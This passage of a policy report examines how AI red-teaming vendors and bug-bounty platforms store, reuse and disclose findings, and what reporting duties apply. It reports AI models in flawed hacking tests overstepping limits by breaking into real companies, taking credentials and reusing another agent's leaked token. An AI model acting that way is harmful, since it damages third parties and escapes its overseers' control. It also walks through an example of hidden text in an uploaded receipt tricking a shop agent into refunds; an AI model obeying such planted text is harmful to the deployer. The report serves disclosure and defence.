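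Staff can also turn past cases into written instructions. Splunk, a software company, describes a tool that helps a security engineer assess vulnerability reports. The engineer adds lessons from reviewed cases to the tool's rules and product knowledge; the tool doesn't train itself. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes a similar agent, calibrated against about 3,300 real reports. Its decisions now match human decisions 85% of the time, and it costs about $2 per report. Both companies handled reports about their own products, so no other customer's secrets were involved. A vendor could use the same method on all its customers' findings.

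These methods differ in how easily the vendor can undo them. If the retailer's finding is in a searchable store, deleting it stops the agent from retrieving it. If an engineer has turned it into a line of instructions, that line remains after the finding is deleted, and people may forget where it came from. Removing the finding's influence from a trained model is harder still and may require retraining it.

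HackerOne's current documentation for its testing agents, *H1 Continuous Testing & Agentic Pentest*, covers more of these methods than the word "training" suggests. The table compares the promises in this and other HackerOne documents with the ways one customer's report could help test another customer's system.

| Method | What changes | Does HackerOne rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a generative model | The model's weights | Yes, for confidential data |
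| Retrieval by an attacking agent | The text in the agent's prompt | Yes, unless a user supplies the report for a test |
| Written rules based on past cases | The agent's instructions | Partly, since it allows lessons from general patterns |
| Training a classifier, a simpler model that sorts reports | The classifier's weights | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the pledge by Singh and Prins covers classifiers. HackerOne says it has used machine learning for many years to find patterns in data and classify vulnerabilities. The pledge is mainly about generative AI, but their summary of it refers to "our models".

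The gap for general patterns matters more. The testing documentation allows HackerOne to use patterns seen across many engagements to guide what the agents try first, and feedback from every engagement to develop the product. *Why Real-World Testing Makes Agentic Pentesting Smarter Over Time* describes how this worked before the launch, when HackerOne ran its agents against more than 100 real web applications. The tests exposed gaps, and the company added coverage for three more classes of vulnerability, sometimes within hours of noticing a problem. Willis, the HackerOne engineer who wrote the piece, says the company learns from "outcomes and patterns" and doesn't train on customers' application data.

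Much of this is harmless and probably good for customers. If a vendor learned from the retailer's test only that agents often obey hidden text in receipts, it could test other shops for the same weakness without revealing anything about the retailer. But a description of where the text was hidden, how it imitated the retailer and which wording worked would be close to the payload itself. HackerOne's promise doesn't define how detailed a pattern can be before it counts as confidential data.

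The documentation does allow a customer's past results to guide later tests of the same programme, which most customers would want. For the retailer, this would mean trying the refund document again after each model update. HackerOne says that if it ever considered training language models on confidential data, it would do so only with the customer's permission. That commitment doesn't mention the researchers who wrote many of the reports.

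### What discourages misuse

HackerOne has a strong reason to keep researchers' trust, because its bounty business depends on their reports. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, argues that human expertise remains valuable because hunters who all use the same AI models share the same blind spots. If researchers took their reports to Intigriti or Bugcrowd instead, HackerOne would lose much of what it sells. About two months after a vague advertisement, researchers' complaints led the company to make a written pledge. But the second dispute suggests that the complaints changed its policy more than its marketing.

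This pressure is probably weaker on an AI red-teaming platform. Its attacks come mostly from the vendor's own attacker models, so there may be no outside author to recognise their method in a new product. The retailer sees only its own results. If the travel agency's report contained a reworked version of the refund document, neither company would probably notice.

The same problem makes lawsuits a weaker deterrent. A customer could sue a vendor for breaking a confidentiality promise, but it would need evidence that the vendor had reused the customer's finding. The vendor could reply that its attacker model had discovered the method independently. That might well be true of a generic attack, since automated attackers find those easily. The vendor's internal logs could settle the question, if it had kept them.

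Dissatisfied customers can also switch to another tool. Agent Security Index compares 16 red-teaming tools, ten of them open source. Switching is easiest for customers who run tests on their own machines, because they already hold the configuration and results. However, the number of independent commercial vendors is shrinking. Among the companies compared, the security company Zscaler now owns SPLX, the software company Anaconda owns Enkrypt AI, and the security company CrowdStrike has agreed to buy Dreadnode. Findings may also remain on a vendor's servers after the customer leaves.

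Competition can also push vendors to use more data. The editor of tl;dr sec argues that it would be illogical for bug-bounty platforms not to use their unique data to build testing agents. Software has better margins than independent researchers' work, and rivals such as XBOW and RunSybil already sell automated testing. A red-teaming vendor faces similar pressure if a competitor's tests find more flaws.

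These restraints probably work best against conduct that outsiders would discover, such as selling payloads or publishing a customer's name. They are much weaker against quiet reuse of the findings in the vendor's own products, where the vendor has the most to gain.

### Why a deployer might not want the record

The deployer also has mixed motives about keeping findings, because they can be evidence of what it knew. OpenAI presents lasting records as a benefit of the Promptfoo deal, promising reports that help companies document their tests, track changes over time and meet compliance requirements. A company accused of carelessness could use such a record to show that it had looked for flaws and fixed them, but the record could help the other side if the company found a flaw and did nothing. No reported court decision appears to depend on a red-team finding against an AI agent, so what follows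 relies on general legal principles.

Suppose the platform recorded the refund finding on 3 March and the retailer put the return rule into code on 10 March. In August, someone uses a similar document to make the agent reveal other shoppers' addresses. In a dispute over improper refunds, the March record would show a prompt repair. In a lawsuit over the addresses, it could show that the retailer knew its agent obeyed hidden text in receipts and had fixed only one of the consequences. Marking the finding as resolved might make the retailer look worse, because the underlying injection still worked.

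Automated testing increases this risk because it produces so many results. A run of several hundred attacks may leave the retailer with dozens of recorded successes, some of them grading errors, and a small security team can't fix them all at once. A plaintiff could later point to the one that resembled the harm and ask why nobody had acted on it. The retailer would be in a better position if someone had reviewed each severe finding and written down why some fixes had to wait.

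A nervous deployer might respond by testing less, leaving its riskiest tools out of the test, or asking for results by phone. It might have its lawyers order the test, hoping legal privilege will keep the report out of court, although courts don't always accept this. It might also delete findings quickly. A routine deletion schedule is usually defensible and reduces what a thief could steal, but deleting records after a lawsuit becomes likely can bring penalties.

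Deleting the findings may not help the deployer much if the vendor keeps a copy. Under a policy like Palo Alto Networks' ten-year limit for malicious content, a court might be able to obtain the refund finding from the vendor long after the retailer had erased its own copy. A short retention period at the vendor therefore helps a retailer worried about lawsuits as well as one worried about thieves. Avoiding tests altogether is a poor defence, because a court may also consider what the retailer should have known, and hidden instructions in uploaded documents are now a well-known risk.

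## How do bug-bounty platforms handle findings, and does the comparison hold?

Bug-bounty platforms have long dealt with companies that would rather keep a flaw quiet, and their contracts cover who may read, use and publish each report. The comparison with AI red-teaming is imperfect because most of these reports concern conventional software. But HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Intigriti all publish their terms, so readers can trace a report through each platform's rules.

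### From submission to repair

Suppose the retailer runs a bounty programme and an outside researcher finds the doctored receipt by hand. The researcher submits a report with steps for reproducing the refund. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, the report starts private, and the retailer's security team can read it at once. HackerOne's staff also handle it if the retailer has hired them to manage the programme. Intigriti's *Researcher Terms & Conditions* give both Intigriti and the company access to every report and the messages about it.

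Under Intigriti's *Community Code of Conduct*, researchers should generally report a flaw on a live system within 48 hours of finding it, and may collaborate only with people who already have access to the same programme. If the retailer's agent revealed another shopper's address, the researcher would have to stop testing, report the leak, and delete any copy of the address by the time they submitted the report.

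Triage comes next, when someone checks that the flaw is real, new and within the programme's scope. Bugcrowd's staff do this for its customers and write instructions for reproducing the flaw. Under Bugcrowd's *Customer Terms and Conditions* (2025), the customer may refuse to pay if those instructions aren't good enough to reproduce it. That test suits conventional bugs better than the refund finding, which worked in only 6 of 20 runs. If the retailer tried the receipt three times, it would see no refund about 34% of the time (0.7³), and might honestly conclude that the report was wrong.

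The customer usually decides on payment. HackerOne's customers set the rewards and judge which reports earn them, while Intigriti pays once the customer confirms the report. Bugcrowd gives its customers less discretion. It recommends a reward, which counts as approved unless the customer objects within five business days that the flaw is out of scope or that the instructions for reproducing it don't work.

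However, Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* offer a reward only to the first person to report an issue, and only if the issue leads to a code or configuration change. The retailer's new check on refunds would qualify. If the retailer instead blamed the model and waited for its developer to release a better one, the researcher might get nothing for a valid finding.

During repair, the customer usually copies the report into its own system. In GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the software company's staff import each valid report into their own issue tracker, where they assign labels and due dates. The platform's access rules then cover only the copy on the platform, and the customer decides when to call the flaw resolved. GitLab may pay an approved award after 30 days even if it hasn't yet confirmed a fix.

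### Who decides on publication

HackerOne offers customers three disclosure settings. Under the default, either the customer or the researcher can ask to publish a closed report. If the customer has marked the report resolved and nobody objects, it becomes public within 30 days. The second setting requires the customer's approval for publication, and the third forbids publication.

HackerOne also lets researchers publish without the company's agreement as a last resort, but it has narrowed the conditions. binreaper's *The Disclosure Gap* (2026), a critic's comparison of bounty platforms, quotes the 2019 version of the rules, which let a researcher publish if the company was "unable or unwilling" to provide a disclosure timeline for 180 days. Under the version of 27 July 2026, a researcher can do so only if the company hasn't responded to a formal request for 180 days, despite reminders at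 least every 30 days. A company can now block publication by replying with a refusal. It can also rule out the last resort in its programme policy, which overrides HackerOne's standards wherever they conflict.

Bugcrowd recommends coordinated disclosure as the default for new public programmes, but the researcher and customer still have to agree on when to publish and in how much detail. If a programme has no stated policy, the researcher may not publish anything. Intigriti has no fixed disclosure period either. Its code requires both Intigriti and the company to approve disclosure, and until they do, the researcher can't reveal even the type of flaw or the size of the reward.

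These rules also cover reports that the company has rejected. On HackerOne, a report closed as "informative" can be published only if both sides agree, whereas a resolved one can become public by default. Bugcrowd applies its disclosure policies to submissions that are out of scope or not reproducible. A company can therefore deny that something is a flaw and still keep the researcher from describing it. If researchers want to keep the right to disclose an out-of-scope flaw, Bugcrowd advises them to report it directly to the company instead.

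A researcher who disagrees can ask for mediation. HackerOne's mediators are its employees, and the customer on the other side of the dispute pays HackerOne. Intigriti can appoint five independent security professionals, but only if the customer consents.

Customers can choose to be far more open. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, keeps reports private while it works on them, then publishes them all, including the mistaken ones. Its founder writes in *curl security moves again* (daniel.haxx.se) that an open-source project should be as transparent as possible. But curl has no sales to protect, and its developers can fix the code themselves.

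### Who owns a report and how long it lasts

The three platforms treat ownership differently. Bugcrowd's researchers assign their results to Bugcrowd. Intigriti's researchers keep the intellectual property and license it to the affected company so that it can assess the flaw and improve its own security. Under its *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026), HackerOne claims no ownership but takes a permanent, transferable licence to use reports for its business, including developing products.

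Ownership affects whom the customer can tell. Intigriti's licence would probably let the retailer send the receipt to its model developer, because the developer could help secure the agent. Bugcrowd treats results as confidential to both itself and the customer, and neither may give them to a third party without the other's written consent. The retailer would therefore need Bugcrowd's consent to tell the developer, which is the only company able to retrain the model.

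The platforms also keep some rights to use what they learn. Bugcrowd may use identifiable results only to provide the service, but it may use de-identified results for any purpose, forever. As with the red-teaming contracts, removing the retailer's name would leave most of the payload intact. Intigriti may use anonymous or statistical information commercially.

HackerOne's terms are harder to reconcile. Its *General Terms and Conditions* (2024), which its newer customer terms incorporate, allow it to use confidential information to improve its services and train AI models, provided it doesn't disclose the information to unauthorised third parties. Its *Customer Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms and Conditions* (2026) are stricter, and require a customer's consent before HackerOne trains generative AI on that customer's data. Without consent, HackerOne can still use the data for other kinds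 of machine learning, which would include training a classifier, but it can't train a shared or general-purpose model.

The same AI terms contain a better safeguard than de-identification, because it protects the flaw as well as the customer's name. HackerOne owns the aggregated data that its AI features produce, but promises not to use it in a way that "discloses Customer-specific vulnerabilities or security information". That promise might not cover a payload that works on many customers' agents, since the weakness isn't specific to one customer.

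None of the three sets a clear date for deleting reports after a programme closes. HackerOne's *Customer Terms and Conditions* (2026) free the company from any duty to keep a customer's data after the contract ends but don't require it to delete the data. Bugcrowd's customers can read reports through the platform only while the programme lasts, and their contract doesn't require Bugcrowd to delete its copy. A customer that forgot to export its reports could lose access to them while Bugcrowd still had them.

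Intigriti keeps submission data for as long as the researcher is registered, which could be many years after the customer has left. But it encrypts each customer's reports with keys unique to that customer. According to a description from early 2024, deleting the customer's account destroys the keys, so any remaining copy should become unreadable.

Staff at all three platforms may need to read reports. Intigriti gives its triage team access by role, has them work on an isolated virtual machine, and reviews employees' access every quarter. HackerOne's *Data & Information Security* (2023) promises individual staff accounts and logs of what each person does. These logs help catch misuse like the HackerOne employee's in 2022, but they don't help prevent it.

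### Where an automated platform differs

The table compares the stages of a bounty report with those of a finding on a hosted red-teaming platform. It describes the usual arrangement because contracts vary.

| Stage | Bug-bounty platform | Hosted red-teaming platform |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The researcher, the customer and often platform staff can read the report. The researcher decides what to report. | The customer, the vendor and any outside model host can read the finding. Software decides what to record. |
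| Triage | Platform staff or the customer's team read it. The customer normally has the final say. | A grader model gives the verdict. The vendor's or customer's staff may review it. |
| Payment | The customer decides whether the report earns a reward. | The customer pays for the service, so no one has to approve each finding. |
| Repair | The customer's engineers read a copy and decide when the flaw is resolved. | The same, though the model developer may control the part that needs repair. |
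| Disclosure | The researcher can ask. The customer can usually refuse. | The contract decides. Often nobody outside it knows there is anything to disclose. |
| After the contract | The researcher still knows the attack, and the platform may keep a copy. | The vendor may keep a copy. |

The biggest difference is that a bug bounty involves an outside researcher. Even under a strict confidentiality agreement, the researcher knows about the flaw, can ask what happened to it, and may notice if the fix doesn't work. HackerOne's researchers also noticed when its advertising seemed to conflict with its promises about their data. On an automated platform, the vendor and the customer may be the only ones who know about a flaw, and neither has much reason to publish it. Publishing would embarrass the customer, and the vendor wants the customer to renew its contract. A rule that both sides must agree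 to disclosure, which is a compromise in a bounty, therefore comes close to prohibiting disclosure on these platforms.

The researcher is also a security risk, because they remember the attack and may have a copy on a laptop. An automated platform involves no outside researcher, so findings are easier to keep secret. That secrecy helps protect against theft but also makes flaws easier to ignore.

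Volume also weakens the comparison. By 2026 curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and its founder was spending almost every working day on them. An automated test can produce that many findings in minutes. If the retailer runs 400 attacks a week and 5% succeed, that makes 20 findings a week, or 1,040 a year. A company can discuss a publication date with each of a few dozen researchers, but nobody will do that for a thousand traces, many of them variations on the same attack.

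Curl's experience also shows how incentives affect report quality. More than 15% of its submissions used to be real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people sent in mistaken reports written with AI. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Reports have since become more numerous and much better, so curl's problem is now the amount of genuine work they create. An automated platform doesn't pay per report, which removes one reason to exaggerate, but its grader can still make mistakes on a large scale.

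Bounty rules are also designed for recipients who can fix the reported flaw. The retailer can fix its refund tool but not the model's tendency to obey hidden text, so in closing the report it would also be deciding on disclosure for companies it knows nothing about. If it added the check and marked the report resolved, HackerOne's default could make the attack public within 30 days of a request, while other shops using the same model were still exposed. If it closed the report as informative because the model was someone else's responsibility, the report could stay private indefinitely.

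Conventional software has this problem too, since many products can share one faulty component. But the component's maintainers can usually release a version that removes the bug, and then publication mainly threatens users who haven't updated. A model developer, however, may only be able to make an attack less likely to work.

### Bounties for the behaviour of AI models

Some model developers run bounties for attacks on their own models. These reports reach someone who can act on them, because the developer can retrain the model or add filters. These programmes tend to be more secretive than ordinary bounties.

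OpenAI has used both approaches. When it opened its conventional bounty on Bugcrowd in 2023, it asked researchers to keep flaws confidential until it authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. In July 2025 it invited selected testers to attack the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on a wide range of forbidden questions. Testers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, responses, findings and communications.

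Anthropic runs its safety bounties with HackerOne. In August 2024 it invited selected researchers to look for universal jailbreaks, offering up to $15,000 for each, and it raised the maximum to $25,000 for a new round in May 2025. By default, HackerOne strictly prohibits disclosure in private programmes like these and tells researchers who intend to publish in any form not to join. Anthropic's programme policy can override that default. Both companies may have set different terms for later rounds.

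Mozilla's 0din programme, which began in 2024, differs in that it pays for attacks on models from several developers. It acts as an intermediary between the researcher and the developer, and has published some of the attacks it bought. In July 2025 it described how instructions hidden in an email could make Google's Gemini add a false security warning to its summary. That attack closely resembles the retailer's receipt example. 0din has also offered companies a feed of threat information based on its submissions, so some subscribers may learn about an attack before the public does.

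The case for secrecy is strongest for the biological bounties. A universal jailbreak may work on other developers' models, and publishing it before anyone has a fix would help people who couldn't have found it themselves. The model's responses can be dangerous too, because a successful test may produce real instructions for causing harm. A non-disclosure agreement also lets a developer give testers access to unreleased safeguards.

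But an agreement that covers every finding hides much more than the payload. A tester couldn't report that the safeguards were weak, or that the developer had left a serious flaw unfixed for a year. Academic researchers, who need to publish, may decide not to take part. The agreement could also stop a tester from warning a second developer whose model was vulnerable to the same attack, although that developer would have good reason to keep the warning private.

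Developers can publish useful results without the dangerous parts. After an earlier round of testing, Anthropic described the strategies that had worked best against its filters, such as rewording a harmful question to look harmless. HackerOne and Bugcrowd both support limited disclosure, in which the two sides publish only part of a report. A developer could likewise release the number of successful attacks, their general type and the time it took to respond, while keeping the prompts secret. Those facts would probably not help an attacker much.

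The argument for secrecy is weaker for the refund finding, because it doesn't show anyone how to make a weapon, and hiding instructions in documents is already a well-known technique. The exact document and the retailer's system prompt and tool list still deserve protection. But once the retailer has added its check, publishing a statement that uploaded receipts had fooled the agent would probably do little harm.

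### Which practices carry over

The bounty platforms' basic protections would work well on a red-teaming platform. Findings should start out private, and staff should have access only when their role requires it. Intigriti's separate encryption keys are especially suitable, because destroying one customer's key could make both the original findings and their backups unreadable. The encryption protects findings if someone steals the stored files, but not if the thief uses the login of an employee who is allowed to read them, or if the vendor has already copied the payload into its attack library.

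Red-teaming vendors could also adopt the rules that bounty platforms impose on researchers. Intigriti forbids researchers from hosting proof of an attack outside its platform and from using unapproved outside tools to process the information needed to reproduce a flaw. Bugcrowd lets researchers use generative AI only in ways that keep confidential information secret. A red-teaming vendor that sends payloads to a model host its customer doesn't know about does roughly what these rules prohibit. The vendor can't avoid using a model, but it could let the customer approve the host first.

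A notification email can leak a finding. When the curl project briefly moved its reports to GitHub, it found that GitHub emailed the full text of each report and offered no way to turn this off. A red-teaming platform can avoid this by emailing a link that requires a login instead.

Contracts should also cover what happens when a customer leaves or the platform is breached. YesWeHack, another bounty platform, promises in its listing on the British government's Digital Marketplace that departing customers can export their reports, messages and audit logs. HackerOne promises to notify customers immediately of any breach it knows of or reasonably suspects. Red-teaming customers should ask for the same promise, given how long Notion's users waited to hear about the Fireworks theft.

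The rules about timing and proof need more changes. A red-teaming platform should judge a finding by how often it can be reproduced, not by whether the customer can repeat it once. Marking a finding as resolved shouldn't start a countdown to publishing the payload, because the customer may have fixed only one of its effects. There is usually no researcher who will follow up on a finding, so the contract has to name someone to do it. Otherwise the vendor and the retailer could follow every confidentiality rule and still leave the model developer unaware of the flaw.

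## Who should be told when a finding affects more than the customer who paid for it?

That silence does more harm when the same attack works against several of the vendor's customers. In an invented example, the platform tries a generic version of the refund document on 12 customers whose agents run on one model and 15 whose agents run on others. The attack works on nine agents in the first group and two in the second. The retailer sees only its own result and would probably blame its system prompt. The vendor can see that the weakness is mostly in the model, but its contracts with the 11 affected customers make the results confidential. It may have no right to tell the model developer, or even to tell the retailer that a travel agency has the same problem.

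Customers have good reasons to want confidentiality. A retailer that expected the vendor to pass on its results might leave the refund tool out of the test. But the developer needs to know only how hidden text imitating the deployer gets past its model, not who the retailer is.

Whether the vendor may warn the developer can depend on how the contract defines derived data. A definition as loose as Astral's might allow the warning, but it might also let the vendor add the payload to its attack library. A definition as strict as Cognition's could prevent both. A customer who wants to allow the warning but forbid the reuse needs a clause that treats them separately.

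The vendor could also build a dummy shop agent on the same model and attack that, which would give it a result from its own system, without any customer's prompt or tools. Terms like Cisco's, which class attack prompts as the vendor's content, would probably allow this. But if the payload counts as the customer's confidential information, running it on a dummy agent might still be a breach. The remaining option is to ask all 11 customers for permission, which could take weeks because none of them gains much by answering quickly.

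### Who could use a warning

| Recipient | What it could do | What it would need to see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Retrain the model, add a filter, warn its own customers | The payload, the model version and the success rate | It may compete with the vendor or learn about a customer |
| Other deployers using the model | Add a check in code, require staff approval, remove a tool | The type of attack and the kind of tool at risk | More recipients make a leak likelier |
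| Affected users | Change a password, watch for phishing | Which of their data or accounts were exposed | A warning about a flaw nobody has used may only cause alarm |
| Authorities | Compare reports from different vendors, warn companies that no vendor can reach | A general description, and the payload only if they must verify it | Their records become a target |

The model developer is usually the best first recipient because it can fix the shared part and knows who its customers are, while the vendor can reach only the companies that pay for its tests. Telling the developer first works badly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers may not know who uses them and can't make anyone install a new version, so warning other deployers matters more.

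Sending the payload to every deployer would be reckless. If 200 companies received it and each independently had a 1% chance of leaking it before the fix, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A notice that uploaded receipts can trigger refunds on a certain model is much safer to circulate, though it would still help some attackers, mainly because they would learn where to look.

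Users should be told last unless someone has used the attack or the test has exposed real data. For example, if the agent printed another shopper's address during the test, that shopper has a stronger claim to a warning than any developer does.

### The Irregular incidents

Irregular tests unreleased models for several AI developers, much as a platform vendor serves many customers. In 2026 a fault in its test environment let models from four developers break into real companies' systems. The case is only a parallel because nobody stole any findings, but it is well documented and shows how news of a shared problem can spread among a supplier, its clients and the public.

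Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompts described the environment to Claude as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. One fictional target shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

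Anthropic found the problem by reading its own logs. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a separate break-in, Anthropic started reviewing 141,006 of its test runs. By 24 July it had found three incidents involving six runs, the earliest from April. Before the review, neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the machines were online. Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July.

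A client therefore discovered the fault before Irregular did, although Irregular ran the environment that all its clients' models had used. Only Irregular could then check whether other clients had the same problem. It notified OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular also said that related incidents had affected other developers. Like Claude, OpenAI's model had exploited a real website because its fictional target had a real company's name.

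The public learned much more slowly. Anthropic published its account on 30 July and OpenAI on 4 August, and Meta confirmed an incident that same week. When Martin asked on 7 August whether any other clients were affected, Irregular said it was still investigating and couldn't give further details. Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular now says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. If so, it already knew about Google when it declined to answer. It may have owed Google confidentiality, though it didn't give that as its reason.

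Google concluded that the hacks didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). That view has some merit. By September Irregular had fixed the fault and Google had contacted the three companies, so an earlier announcement might not have protected anyone directly.

However, silence about a shared cause can lead people to the wrong remedy. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the incidents had looked like separate breakouts at separate companies. That suggests a problem with the models, whereas a single misconfigured supplier suggests a problem with how developers check their suppliers. Both can be true, and Anthropic did criticise how far one of its models had gone to publish a malicious software package. Similarly, if 11 deployers each believe their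 own system prompt is at fault, each will rewrite their prompt and nobody will ask the developer to improve the model.

The companies that the models broke into needed a warning most urgently. Neither of the two that Anthropic could reach had noticed anything. Google's three victims were attacked in May, but Google heard from Irregular only in late July, so the victims may have gone two months without knowing that simple methods such as password guessing worked against them. Anyone else could have used the same methods during that time.

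A second case from that summer shows what a tester can learn by seeing several developers' models at once. Britain's AI Security Institute ran hacking tests with internet access deliberately switched on, and on 28 July it noticed unusual transfers of data. It identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's model. In one, Sol reused an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public. OpenAI could see from its own model's record that the token had been used, but tracing its source probably required the institute's records of both models. The institute told OpenAI about the events on 3 August, six days after detecting them.

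Warning clients was easier for Irregular than it would be for a red-teaming vendor. The fault was in Irregular's own environment, so it could warn OpenAI without revealing anything about Anthropic's model. A vendor's warning about the refund attack would describe a weakness in its customers' systems. Irregular also had only a few large clients to call, and each had security staff who would understand the warning.

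### Whether AI companies accept these reports

A vendor with permission to warn a developer still needs somewhere to send the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, meaning companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the companies from the market-research firm Gartner's lists in nine product categories, then searched company websites, bug-bounty platforms and the standard files in which websites publish security contacts.

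Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. The researchers divided those 48 policies into 422 passages and sorted the passages by theme. Two of the researchers independently classified the same 100 passages to check the sorting, and they agreed closely. The researchers also traced 205 changes to the policies between 2018 and 2025.

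Only 8% of model developers lacked a reporting channel, a much lower share than average, and about half mentioned AI vulnerabilities or listed AI products as in scope. Companies selling data-science and machine-learning platforms did worst, with 68% lacking a channel. The study excluded businesses that merely install a chatbot on their website, such as the retailer, and these may well be harder to reach than the ones it counted.

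A company with a reporting channel may still not accept the report. The table shows how many times the policies placed some common problems in or out of scope.

| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
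| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small because most companies' policies never mention the problems, but the pattern is fairly clear. Companies accept reports about familiar security failures, whatever caused them, and are more reluctant to accept reports about what a model writes. The most common reasons for exclusion were that the report lacked a demonstrable security impact or described expected behaviour. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix completely.

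The refund finding could fail on several of these grounds. The attack moves money, which is a clear impact, but the money belongs to the retailer, not the model developer or another user. A developer could reply that the retailer should have checked refunds in code. The attack worked in only 6 of 20 runs, and five companies excluded AI problems that can't be reproduced reliably. The vendor's evidence from 11 customers would help with both objections because it shows that the weakness recurs in differently built agents, but the contracts keep that evidence confidential.

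Piao and colleagues counted 103 companies as restrictive, because they rejected AI reports or had no reporting channel, and another 115 as silent on the subject. A platform vendor that wanted to warn everyone affected by a shared weakness would therefore often have to find a personal contact. Some of the exclusions may since have been removed, because the researchers collected policies only up to August 2025 and companies were changing them quickly, with at least 20 making AI-related updates in 2024 alone. But the study also found that companies tended to address AI flaws only after academics had studied them or incidents had occurred.

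### A shared route for reports

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed a system for sending one report to many companies, because outside researchers who find a flaw in one developer's model often can't tell who else has it, and attacks such as jailbreaks can also work on other developers' models.

The first part is a standard report that would identify the system and its version, explain how to reproduce the behaviour, name the policy it violates, and estimate how severe and widespread the flaw is. The term "flaw" is deliberately broader than "vulnerability", so that it covers unsafe behaviour that a security team might dismiss as expected. The second part asks developers to accept a wide range of reports and to promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow the rules.

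The third part is a coordination centre. A reporter would send it one report, which it would pass to the model developer and anyone else affected, such as other developers and the companies that deploy their models. The centre would also help set a publication timetable, so that one company's announcement didn't expose the others before they had a fix.

A red-teaming vendor could report the refund weakness once to such a centre, and other developers could then test their own models without learning which customer's agent had failed first. If the vendor belonged to a model developer, as Promptfoo now does, the centre could also keep a competitor from finding out which of its customers had been tested. But the proposal was designed mainly for independent researchers, who can usually decide what to report, and it doesn't give a vendor permission to use a customer's confidential result.

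There has been some progress since. But FLARE-AI, the 2026 comparison of reporting systems, found 12 with very different forms, which suggests that no common standard had taken hold. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated reports of conventional software flaws since 1988, also handles some about AI. In April 2025 it published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on services from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. That is close to what the proposal's third part describes, although a jailbreak is easier to report than a customer's finding because anyone can reproduce it on a public chatbot.

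In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced an agreement among developers to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This could spread a warning quickly among members once one of them had it, but deployers and testing vendors depend on a developer choosing to pass it on.

CVE, the software industry's numbering system for known flaws, has started to cover prompt injection. In June 2025 Microsoft published a CVE entry for a prompt injection flaw in its Copilot assistant. Aim Security's researchers had found the flaw, and Microsoft had already fixed it on its servers. A CVE number is useful when a flaw belongs to one product and has a definite fix, but much less useful for a model's general tendency to obey hidden text.

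### What European law requires

A legal duty to report could resolve the conflict with confidentiality, because commercial contracts usually allow a company to disclose what the law requires. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU, introduced such a duty on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national security-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users.

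The duty covers a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. An authorised red-team test doesn't meet that condition, and the act's introductory text says flaws found through good-faith testing should be exempt from mandatory notification. The retailer and the vendor could therefore keep the refund finding private indefinitely, even after seeing the attack succeed against 11 agents. The duty could begin if someone stole the finding and used it.

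Even then, the act might not apply to the agent. It covers products placed on the market, along with any remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs to work. An agent that runs only on the retailer's website is probably not covered, because the act generally excludes websites that don't support a product's functions. If the retailer offered the same agent in a phone app, the app would probably count as a product and the agent as part of it. The act would more clearly cover a company that sells support-agent software for other businesses to install.

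It is harder to tell whether the act covers hosted models. A model that customers reach only over the internet looks like a service, and other European rules cover many services. If its developer also sells an app that depends on the model, the act may cover the model as part of the app. The same flaw could therefore be reportable in one product but not in another that uses the same model.

As the manufacturer of any on-premises testing edition it places on the market, the platform vendor would have to report an exploited flaw in that software. Customers would then learn that their findings might be at risk, but a model developer wouldn't learn about the findings themselves.

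A later duty comes closer to solving the problem. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, even if no one has exploited it. A company that shipped support-agent software with an open-weight model inside would probably have to tell the model's developer about the refund attack, if a prompt injection counts as a vulnerability in the model. It is less clear whether a hosted model counts as a component.

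The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. An incident qualifies only if it has serious consequences, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, so an improper refund in a test wouldn't count.

### What Chinese law requires

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since 1 September 2021, require reports much earlier. A product's maker must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited it. The report must cover the product and version, the technical characteristics of the flaw, and the likely harm. If the flaw is in another supplier's component, the maker must also notify that supplier immediately.

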